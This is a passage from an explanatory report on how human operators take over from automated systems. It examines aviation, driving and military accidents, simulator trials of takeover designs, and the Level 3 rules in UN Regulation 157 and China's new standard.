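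Uber had also made the operator's task harder. It had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked what the remaining one was doing. It had arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them without any action by the driver, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

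### Two hands-free Fords

Drivers of cars sold to the public can fail in much the same way. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise. Both cars hit stationary vehicles on motorways at night, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the collisions.

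In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford was travelling at 120 km/h before it hit a Honda that had stopped ahead in the same lane. The Ford had alerted its driver twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last five seconds, he looked mostly at the central screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds.

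The monitoring system nevertheless rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It gave an alert only when a driver looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for about 96 per cent of the time without triggering an alert. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." A glance that short may let a driver see an object without understanding what it is.

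He probably had enough time to avoid the Honda. A driver ahead of him had just changed lanes to get around it, quickly but without jerking the wheel. She estimated that the crash happened 5 to 15 seconds after her lane change, so her car was probably out of his way for at least five seconds. He had to brake hard about two seconds before impact to stop in time, which left him at least three seconds to notice the Honda and decide what to do.

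The driver in the Philadelphia crash was travelling at about 116 km/h through roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h. The NTSB attributed her failure to respond partly to alcohol. It also thought she had probably been using her phone. The monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of her. Because she was impaired and speeding, this crash is weaker evidence about automation than the one in San Antonio. Moments earlier, another driver had swerved in time to miss the same stationary cars, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

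Ford pointed out that the investigation found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the alert timer in San Antonio worked as Ford had designed it.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots worked on the problem throughout, so inattention can't explain the loss of the aircraft. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, established what happened after the autopilot disconnected.

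| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An alarm sounds. The pilot flying takes control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
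| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Recovery requires lowering the nose, but the pilot flying mostly pulled back to raise it. The BEA attributes the violence of his first movements to surprise and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It found his first reaction fairly easy to understand, but could only suggest reasons why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in stopping the aircraft from rolling, or he may have been carrying out a climb he had wanted to make earlier.

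The cockpit gave the crew little help working out what was wrong. The computers had detected that the speed measurements disagreed but displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. An unrelated alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and then came back. Around the time of the second stall warning, it indicated that the nose should go up.

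The stall warning was misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds became too low for the computers to accept, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning restarted. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it could have seemed to the crew to be causing the stall.

The co-pilots' training had not prepared them for this. Both had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. They had also practised dealing with unreliable speed readings, but without the stream of messages that appeared on the night of the accident.

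The crew had less than four minutes of usable time. The aircraft was beyond the limits of normal flight within the first minute. The BEA thought that by about two minutes, only an exceptionally purposeful crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The crew still had far longer than a driver facing a crash, and the safest first response was easy. If the pilot flying had kept the aircraft's angle and thrust roughly as they were, it would probably have stayed under control until the speed readings returned.

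The other pilot noticed the climb and told him to descend. The pilot flying partly complied, and after about 44 seconds he had lowered the nose from 11 degrees to about 6. The other pilot then went back to diagnosing the fault and switched the source of his colleague's speed display, which accidentally left the wrong speed showing for longer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. In two accidents, false sensor readings activated MCAS when nothing was wrong with the flight path.

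Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off, warning of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected it with a switch on the control column, but about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. It later activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation until the last few, which they only partly corrected.

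A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. Their captain cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. When he restored it, the problem returned, so he knew which system was responsible and cut the power again. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, Indonesia's final accident report found that this crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and stop MCAS.

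The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, also seem to have used the right switches. After the second MCAS activation, they discussed cutting the power and apparently did so soon afterwards. This prevented further activations but left the stabiliser tilted, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to fly level. About half a minute before the impact, they apparently restored the power and made two brief corrections. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived. The crash killed 157 people.

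The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) criticises how Boeing assessed the danger of unwanted stabiliser movement on the 737 MAX. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement and act on it immediately. It tested this with pilots in a simulator, but left out the shaking column, conflicting readings and other alerts that a faulty sensor also produces. In both accidents, the pilots had to deal with all of these at the same time as the stabiliser movement.

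ThePrint reports that Boeing expected pilots to recognise a failure within one second and react within three more. The crew who landed safely needed 55 times as long, but the two figures measure somewhat different things. Pilots responded quickly to the aircraft's movement. The Ethiopian captain, for example, began to correct the first activation about three seconds after it ended. Finding the cause took longer, so a test that timed only the first correction would have made the crews look well prepared.

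Indonesia's investigators told victims' families that Boeing's assumptions had followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). They also said the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond. The NTSB stressed that its recommendations did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so they can't be used to judge how much better another crew might have done.

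### The Patriot battery

In March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because of the jet's flight path. The system also sent an identification request but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed they were under attack.

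A minute is enough time to think, but the crew had little evidence that could have changed their minds. The classification criteria covered missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked a full picture of nearby aircraft. The inquiry thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

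The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had put less emphasis on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have seemed very dangerous to people who thought a missile was heading for them. The crew could legally refuse to fire, but they had little practical basis for doing so.

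### What the Qantas 72 crew had

Qantas flight 72, also an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when one of its three flight-data units began sending false readings. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), the autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, and a stream of fault messages appeared.

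About two minutes later, the flight-control computers acted on false readings of the aircraft's angle to the air and pushed the nose down sharply. The captain pulled back on his control stick. The aircraft did not seem to respond at first, but he was able to level off after losing 650 feet. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the computers caused a second, milder one, and he recovered again. The crew could not rule out a third dive, so they diverted to an airfield at Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first.

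Everyone survived, but the dives injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, many of whom were not wearing seat belts. No pilot could have reacted fast enough to prevent most of those injuries, and the investigators praised the crew's judgement.

The Qantas captain had several advantages over the other crews. He had been flying by hand for most of the two minutes before the first dive. It was daylight, and he could compare his unreliable display with the standby instruments and the other pilot's display. The Air France co-pilots were flying in the dark at the edge of a cloud layer, and they briefly had no reliable speed reading.

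His task was also simpler. When the nose drops, a pilot's obvious and well-practised response is to pull it up. That was the right response here, and he could make it without first finding the cause. The false commands were brief, so the aircraft soon responded to his controls again, whereas MCAS kept reactivating until the pilots cut its power. The Qantas crew succeeded partly because they were skilled, but also because the fault left them able to use that skill.

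### Sorting the failures

Most of the accidents involved more than one kind of failure.

| Failure | Where it mattered most |
|---|---|
| Too little time | Tempe, once the car had predicted the collision |
| Time left unused | Tempe before that point, and both Ford crashes |
| Misleading displays or data | Air France 447, both 737 MAX crashes, the Patriot |
| Competing alarms | Air France 447, both 737 MAX crashes |
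| No suitable practice | Air France 447, Lion Air 610, the Patriot |
| No real authority | Both 737 MAX crashes and, in practice, the Patriot |

Lack of time does not fully explain any of these accidents. It comes closest to explaining the Tempe crash, but only if we measure from when the software recognised the emergency. The operator had several seconds if we measure from when an attentive person could have seen the pedestrian. NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot crashes supports the same conclusion.

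The right remedy depends on the kind of failure. An earlier alert would probably have helped the Uber operator, who had already shown she could respond to one. It would have done less for the Air France pilots, who already had too many alerts. More time would have helped the Patriot crew mainly by letting the computer correct its error.

I count the 737 MAX crashes as failures of authority because the pilots' corrections did not last. Each time they raised the nose with the electric trim switch, the automated system MCAS could lower it again five seconds later. They could stop MCAS by cutting power to the trim motor, but that also disabled the switch.

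Giving people more authority has its own dangers, because a car that lets its driver correct bad decisions generally lets the driver override good ones too. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* that the driver had overridden the car's driver-assistance system.

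### How much of this was instinct

The first seconds of Air France 447 best fit the claim that standby operators respond by instinct. The BEA describes the pilots' decision to take manual control as a learned reflex, and surprise probably made the pilot flying move the stick too far. The Uber operator's last-moment turn of the wheel may also have been a reflex, since she had been looking at the road for only about a second.

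In the other accidents, instinct played a smaller part. The Ford drivers did not respond at all. The Lion Air pilots repeatedly corrected the same problem for several minutes, and the Ethiopian pilots discussed which switches to use. The Patriot crew had time to deliberate but mostly did what their training and the computer had led them to do, which is closer to approving a machine's proposal than to reacting without thought.

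Instinct was not always harmful. The pilots of Air France 447 and Qantas 72 both pulled back on the stick soon after trouble began. This saved the Qantas aircraft, which was diving, but destabilised the Air France one, which had been flying almost level. The theory of recognition-primed decisions would predict this difference. The Air France pilots still had most of a minute to undo the first pull and avoid the crash, and they failed mainly because they did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

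### What so few accidents can't establish

Investigators know how each accident ended, which can make the right action look more obvious than it was. The Qantas and Air France crews both heard stall warnings. The Qantas crew correctly treated theirs as false, while the Air France crew never mentioned theirs and may also have thought they were false. A reader who knows the outcomes can easily call the Qantas crew sceptical and the Air France crew careless, but neither crew knew how its flight would end.

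A more serious problem is that investigators mostly study cases in which someone died or nearly did. The BEA partly avoided this by examining earlier flights that had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude and landed safely. None of those crews carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, and almost all who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. The Air France crew had the same two failings, so these can't explain the crash by themselves. The difference was probably the large and continued nose-up movements.

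The two Lion Air flights are an even closer comparison, because the aircraft and the fault were the same and only the crew and the day differed. The first crew found the solution, landed safely and reported several alerts to an engineer. The aircraft took off again the next day with another crew, who did not find the solution, and it crashed. The two flights show that the emergency was survivable, but not what proportion of crews would have survived it. Boeing needed to know that proportion before the aircraft carried passengers, and investigating a single accident could not have provided it.

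## Trials of designs meant to help the operator

With a fixed time budget, drivers who resume control slowly have less time left for the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues favour an adaptive time budget, which is meant to correct this. The car predicts how much time its driver will need and adds a takeover buffer before issuing a request.

### Fitting the warning to the driver

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* derives such a rule from the Delft simulator experiment, in which 57 drivers each took over nine times with seven seconds' warning. The nine drives combined three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three levels of the n-back memory task. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt more at risk. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision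 but did not significantly affect how hard they braked or steered.

Every driver had seven seconds to take over, and those who did so within about two seconds, leaving a buffer of five or six, did best. The experimenters did not assign these buffers, so the faster drivers may have done better because they were more alert or had an easier scene in front of them. Giving a slow driver the same buffer might not produce the same result. Li, Wang and co-workers varied the buffer and found that drivers liked four seconds best.

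After each takeover, the Delft drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. The proposed rule follows their answers:

time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 seconds, if the prediction is three seconds or less

time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 seconds, if it is longer.

A driver predicted to take two seconds would get a budget of 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to take four would get 9.30. Oddly, the budget drops from 9.35 seconds to 8.40 when the prediction rises from 3.0 seconds to 3.1.

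No driver has yet experienced the adaptive time budget, but the rule matched drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with a 13 per cent smaller average error. This is a weak test, because drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a longer fixed budget might have done just as well. Mercedes-Benz has given its Level 3 drivers a fixed ten seconds, which is more than the rule would give anyone predicted to take less than 4.7 seconds.

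Predicting the takeover time is harder than choosing the buffer. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) trained models on 479 takeovers from the same experiment. Thirteen driver characteristics, including age, mileage and trust in automation, explained about 1 per cent of the variation in takeover times. Adding "spare capacity", drivers' rating of their own ability to handle the takeover minus their rating of how demanding it was, raised this to 14 per cent, with an average error of 0.94 seconds. But drivers gave these ratings after the takeover, when they knew how it had gone. A car would need something it can measure beforehand, such as eye movements or heart rate.

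Some published results look much better because they concern averages. When Liang grouped the takeovers by spare capacity, a straight line explained 96 per cent of the variation in the groups' average times. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual takeovers, which the car has to predict. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used data from a meta-analysis. Their model also predicted average times rather than individual drivers' times, with an average error of about half a second.

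Liang's figures imply that takeover times had a standard deviation of about 1.31 seconds, and that the best model's errors had a standard deviation of about 1.21 seconds. If both followed a normal curve, a car that made no prediction would have to allow 3.0 seconds more than the average takeover time to cover 99 per cent of takeovers. A car using the model would have to allow 2.8 seconds more than the predicted time. By this rough estimate, prediction reduces the margin by 0.2 seconds, but a slow driver whom the model wrongly predicts to be fast gets a later request than a cautious fixed time budget would have given.

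Liang intends adaptive budgets for takeovers that the car can predict, such as at the end of a motorway or before roadworks. She says the car needs an automated fallback for sudden obstacles.

### Letting the automation back up the driver

Another approach reverses the usual roles. The person drives, a camera tracks their eyes, and the automation takes over if they look away for too long.

Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested a backup that steers when the driver looks away. Their 31 participants had to change a CD while steering a simulated car at 70 km/h. The backup began steering after they looked away for 1.5 seconds and returned control after they watched the road for 4.5 seconds. In another condition, the automation steered until the driver looked away and then forced them to take over, much as some Level 2 cars switch off when the driver is inattentive.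 The median driver's largest drift from the centre of the lane was 1.67 metres with the backup, 2.49 metres when driving manually, and 3.14 metres with the forced handover. Twenty-two people preferred the backup and one preferred the forced handover. But drivers looked away more when they had the backup, which did no harm here because the automation never failed and the road was empty.

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, added obstacles that the automation would drive straight into. They assigned 91 students to supervise automation, drive with a backup or drive without automation. All did a memory task on a laptop at the same time. During a drive of less than three minutes, a fallen tree appeared about five seconds ahead, and later a stalled motorcycle appeared about two seconds ahead.

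The supervising drivers did not respond to 16 of 52 obstacles (31 per cent). Drivers with the backup failed to notice or try to avoid 3 of 102 (3 per cent). Keeping a hand on the wheel seemed to help the supervisors with the tree. Of the 13 who did so, 2 ignored the tree, compared with 10 of the 13 whose hands were off the wheel. Having a hand on the wheel made no difference with the motorcycle.

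However, many of the drivers who tried to avoid an obstacle still hit it. Drivers with the backup hit 45 of their 102 obstacles, while those driving without automation hit none of 24. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the collisions to malfunctions in the simulation. In another 19, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. Because of a software error, drivers had to watch the road for four seconds, instead of the intended two, to regain control. The motorcycle was visible for only about two seconds, so even the intended delay would have used up all of that time. The researchers counted responses rather than collisions for the supervising drivers, so the study cannot show which arrangement led to fewer crashes.

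Some drivers had a backup that took over whenever they looked away, while others had one that took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. This restriction cut the time under automated control from 56 to 17 per cent, and drivers who could see when the backup was on liked it better. Based on drivers' own ratings and the time the car spent off the road, Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the restriction did not reduce safety. But drivers with the restricted version hit 33 of 50 obstacles, compared with 12 of 52 for the others. The malfunctions may explain part of this gap. Speed may also explain part of it, since the unrestricted backup slowed the car every time the driver looked away.

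The researchers also didn't tell about half of the drivers with the backup that they had it, reasoning that people can't rely on something they don't know about. Keeping it secret made no measurable difference, and would be hard to do in a car sold to the public.

### Sharing the steering

In shared steering, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel. The driver can feel the automation's force, and the automation can measure the driver's. This avoids an abrupt handover because the driver never fully lets go. George and colleagues compared shared steering with traded control, in which pushing the wheel with more than a small threshold force gives the driver full control until they have relaxed their grip for a second. In every automated trial, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist while overtaking.

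With shared steering, the 24 drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner and used less force on the wheel. Their minimum time to collision was also longer, but only by about a third of a standard deviation.

Part of the faster reaction may come from how the experimenters measured it. With shared steering, they recorded a reaction as soon as the driver's force opposed the automation's. Because the automation was steering into the danger, the arm reflex that resists a wheel turning by itself would have counted as a quick and correct response. The longer time to collision is better evidence that shared steering helped, but it is a smaller effect.

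Drivers complained about forces that opposed what they intended to do, and about manoeuvres that came too early or too late. One said the car had tried to return to its lane too soon. Another felt less responsible when the wheel seemed to force a move on them, or when the car could have finished the manoeuvre without them. With traded control, several disliked having to readjust after an abrupt takeover. The more the car's force conflicted with their own, the less drivers felt that the car understood them, although it was following a fixed path regardless of what they intended.

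Drivers reported more control in trials where they had reacted later, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how well they were doing. George and colleagues suggest that a large, late correction may feel more like being in control than a small, early one. A company that tuned its steering to please drivers could therefore make them react later.

The experimenters fixed the speed at 50 km/h and gave drivers no pedals, so the results don't show whether shared steering helps someone who needs to brake. George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary.

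### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

When software advises the person making a decision, that person may never form their own opinion. Officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. They see its rating first and then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that they disagree with the rating only 3.2 per cent of the time.

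Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rate how likely a defendant was to be guilty, either before or after seeing a rating from a supposed AI system. In the last of three cases, the system's rating contradicted the statements. In that case, 66 per cent of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the wrong rating first.

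The people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43 per cent gave the right answer at this stage, not significantly more than the 34 per cent in the group that saw the rating first. Few people in either group simply copied the machine. The wrong advice mostly made people unsure. The published counts imply that 67 of the 150 chose "medium", which was neither the machine's answer nor the one the evidence supported.

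A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, had much the same result. In the three cases where the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and those who had already seen it put the probability at 28. But once everyone had seen the wrong ratings, 31 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second got all three cases right.

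People who judge first therefore form a better opinion, but they then give it up. An organisation could still use that opinion by recording it and sending any disagreement with the AI to someone else. Agudo and colleagues recommend something similar, in which the AI's output serves as a second opinion and another person or a committee settles any conflict.

Having operators judge a case before they see the advice, or sending disagreements to a committee, takes time. According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people in a hurry were significantly faster when they saw the advice first. Time pressure also slightly increased over-reliance among those who judged first, although judging first is meant to reduce it. The delay may be acceptable at passport control, where matching two faces takes roughly a tenth of the target time for each passenger.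 A Patriot crew with a minute to decide could perhaps have had time to judge first too, but not to send disagreements to a committee.

### Stopping without the driver

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. It slows down and stops in its lane, or on the shoulder if there is one and the car can change lanes by itself.

However, while the car waits for the driver to respond, it uses up road it would need for braking. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h detects a stationary obstacle and issues a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car can brake gently, at 4 metres per second squared, or harder, at 8. The table shows how long it can wait before it has to start braking.

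| Time budget | Longest wait before gentle braking | Longest wait before hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

With a seven-second time budget, a gentle stop would require the car to start braking slightly before the average driver in the motorway experiment took any action.

The car could instead start slowing down as soon as it issued the request. By braking at only 2.4 metres per second squared, it would stop just short of the obstacle after 14 seconds, twice the original time budget. The driver would have longer to understand the situation, and the car would stop safely if they never did. However, the car would slow down for every request, including those that an alert driver could have handled without braking, and the traffic behind would have to slow down too.

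Stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous, because it leaves the car stationary, like the Honda that the Ford hit in San Antonio. The manoeuvre does not help with a silent failure either, because a car will not stop for an obstacle it has not detected.

### Advice from a remote assistant

A driverless car that has stopped safely can wait for help, as in the earlier example of the empty bag. The remote assistant doesn't have to take over the driving or regain awareness of the traffic, and can study the car's camera images for as long as necessary.

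The delay depends on how many cars each assistant serves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 cars each need help once an hour on average, at random times, and that answering takes a minute on average but varies widely. One assistant would be busy for 50 minutes of every hour, but because requests would often arrive together, the average car would wait five minutes for an answer to begin, by the standard formula for such queues. With two assistants, the wait would fall to about 13 seconds. Even two would not be enough if a power cut put out the traffic lights across a city and most of the cars needed help at once.

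A remote assistant can also be wrong, because they see only what the cameras show and the question they are asked may already contain the car's interpretation, as in "May the car drive over this bag?" They are then in much the same position as the people who saw the AI's rating before judging the defendant. It might help to ask the assistant what the object is before showing them the car's guess, and a stationary car can wait the extra seconds.

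### Whether this is still human control

These designs arguably restore human control by moving it to a point where people can exercise it well. George and colleagues draw on a philosophical account of "meaningful human control", under which the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people, and responsibility for that behaviour must be traceable to at least one of them. The relevant people can include engineers and regulators as well as the driver, and nobody has to intervene at the last moment. On this account, a car that stops by itself may be under human control, because people decided in advance, with time to think, that it should stop.

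The opposing answer is that using these designs means giving up on human intervention. A minimal risk manoeuvre works just as well with a sleeping driver as with an attentive one, so its safety doesn't depend on the driver's judgement. But engineers can plan only for situations they foresee, and, as Bainbridge argued, designers leave the operator to deal with the rest. If the operator can't do that in the seconds available, nobody controls what happens in an unforeseen emergency.

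Which answer fits a design better depends on what happens when nobody responds. A car that has stopped for advice keeps waiting, and an official's decision can usually wait too. People have real control in these cases because the design has removed the deadline. With an adaptive budget or shared steering, the car may still crash if the driver does nothing, unless it also has a fallback. These designs can make a good response more likely, but the trials so far don't show that drivers can reliably respond well within a few seconds. For sudden hazards on the road, the second answer is closer to the truth, and a manufacturer that depends on an automatic stop should justify the car's safety by how well that stop works.

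## What laws and technical rules assume about the operator

Regulators require Level 3 cars to give the driver a chance to take over, and to stop by themselves if the driver doesn't respond. The details of the first requirement are based on assumptions about what drivers can do. Laws on automated decisions about people, such as credit or welfare decisions, are based on similar assumptions about the reviewers of those decisions.

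### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping, a form of Level 3 driving for motorways and similar roads. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop, but normally it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting. This minimum wait is different from a time budget, which is the time left before the car reaches its limit or hits something.

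The actual time budget depends on why the car needs the driver. Before a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the car must make the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. The regulation tells manufacturers to aim for braking of no more than 4 metres per second squared in this manoeuvre. With the speed in metres per second, a car that keeps its speed for the full ten seconds therefore needs at least

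time budget = 10 + speed / (2 × 4).

This comes to 14.5 seconds at 130 km/h and 12.1 seconds at 60 km/h. In the earlier worked example of older drivers who had been reading, about 1 per cent would have less than four seconds left for the manoeuvre if given 14.5 seconds, and about 4 per cent if given 12.1 seconds. For planned events, the rule fits the evidence fairly well.

Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather and a load falling from a lorry. The car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects one, however close it is. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. It would reach the lorry in 5.5 seconds, so the driver can't have ten seconds to respond. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system may operate, and to keep driving while it waits for a response. Braking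 at 5 metres per second squared would stop it in 130 metres. If braking more gently than that can't prevent a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving by itself.

In most of the simulator experiments, by contrast, only the driver could prevent the crash. Their crash rates therefore don't predict how often an approved car would crash. They are closer to how often it would crash if its own safeguards failed.

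The regulation also limits what the car has to achieve. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision only if the time to collision is longer than

speed difference / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

and if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For a car travelling 50 km/h faster than the vehicle cutting in, the threshold is about 1.5 seconds. Below it, a driver who has been reading could hardly help either. The regulation forbids the system to switch itself off in such cases, which rules out a last-moment handover like the one in Tempe.

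The main exception to the ten-second wait is a severe failure, such as the loss of the brakes or the power supply. The car may then start its automatic stop immediately, and the regulation accepts that the system may no longer meet the usual requirements. The system must still aim to make a safe handover possible, but the regulation sets no minimum time for it. The driver may therefore have the least time when the car is least able to drive itself safely, which is the problem Bainbridge described in 1983. The regulation treats severe failures of the automation as very unlikely, and if that is right, few drivers will ever have practised dealing with one.

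### What the car checks about the driver

Under Regulation 157, the car must make a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has not detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must make a takeover request.

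A driver could fall asleep just after the car had confirmed both signs. The car might then take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 and wait another 10 before starting to stop. In those 55 seconds it would cover about two kilometres at 130 km/h. The car is still driving, so the delay alone isn't dangerous. But if roadworks appear during the first 30 seconds, the request to take over will go to a sleeping driver, and safety will depend on the automatic stop.

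Blinking doesn't show that a driver knows what the traffic is doing. At Level 3 the driver doesn't need to know until the handover, but the check at that point is also weak. During a takeover request, the car may hand over control once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and the system has confirmed that the driver is attentive. One sign of attention is enough, such as looking mainly at the road ahead or looking at the mirrors. A driver who holds the wheel and uses the off switch doesn't have to pass that check. The Dutch driving assessors often pressed the takeover buttons before they knew the reason for the request. On the Volvo track, more than a quarter of the supervising drivers hit an object they were looking at.

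Other parts of the regulation fit the evidence better. A takeover request must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and within four seconds it must become more insistent and include vibration or another signal the driver can feel. The car must also shut down any film or game on its own screens, but it can't do this to the driver's phone. In the simulator studies, handheld devices delayed takeovers much more than fixed screens did.

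The regulation also addresses the accidental overrides in the Tesla crash files. Manufacturers must protect the off switch against unintended use, for example by requiring a double press. The system also must not leave cruise control running when it switches off, which Autopilot did. The car may weaken or block a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This could stop a startled driver from swerving into an occupied lane, but only if the car has detected the other vehicle.

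A separate UN regulation, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, requires that the assistance in Level 2 cars not harm road safety or the driver's control of the vehicle. This is difficult to verify by monitoring drivers, because the drivers in many of the Tesla crashes and the Ford driver in San Antonio met their systems' criteria for attention.

### China's standard and the next UN regulation

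China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Sun Hang, who helped to draft the standard, told Xinhua that a Level 3 car must check that the driver is in the seat and belted (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). The car must also assess whether the driver is able to take over, using at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, over periods of no more than 30 seconds. These monitoring requirements are close to the UN rule and have the same weakness.

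In *L3、L4级自动驾驶，离我们还有多远？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, Xiong Lu, an automotive engineer at Tongji University, says that a Level 3 system must give the driver ten seconds to take over in dangerous situations it can't handle. No car can guarantee this for every danger, as the example of the lorry shows. The ten seconds are realistic only if the car can detect the problem in advance or keep itself safe until the driver takes over.

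Under the Chinese standard, a car should try to stop at the roadside, clear of traffic, if the driver doesn't respond. Regulation 157 allows a car to stop in its lane if it can't reach anywhere better. Stopping at the roadside is safer for the people behind, but a car may not always be able to do it, for example after a serious failure or on a road without a shoulder.

A newer UN regulation, No. 185, covers automated driving more broadly, including cars that need no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the new global rules in June. The regulation is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), member countries have six months from 30 July to object, and it fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

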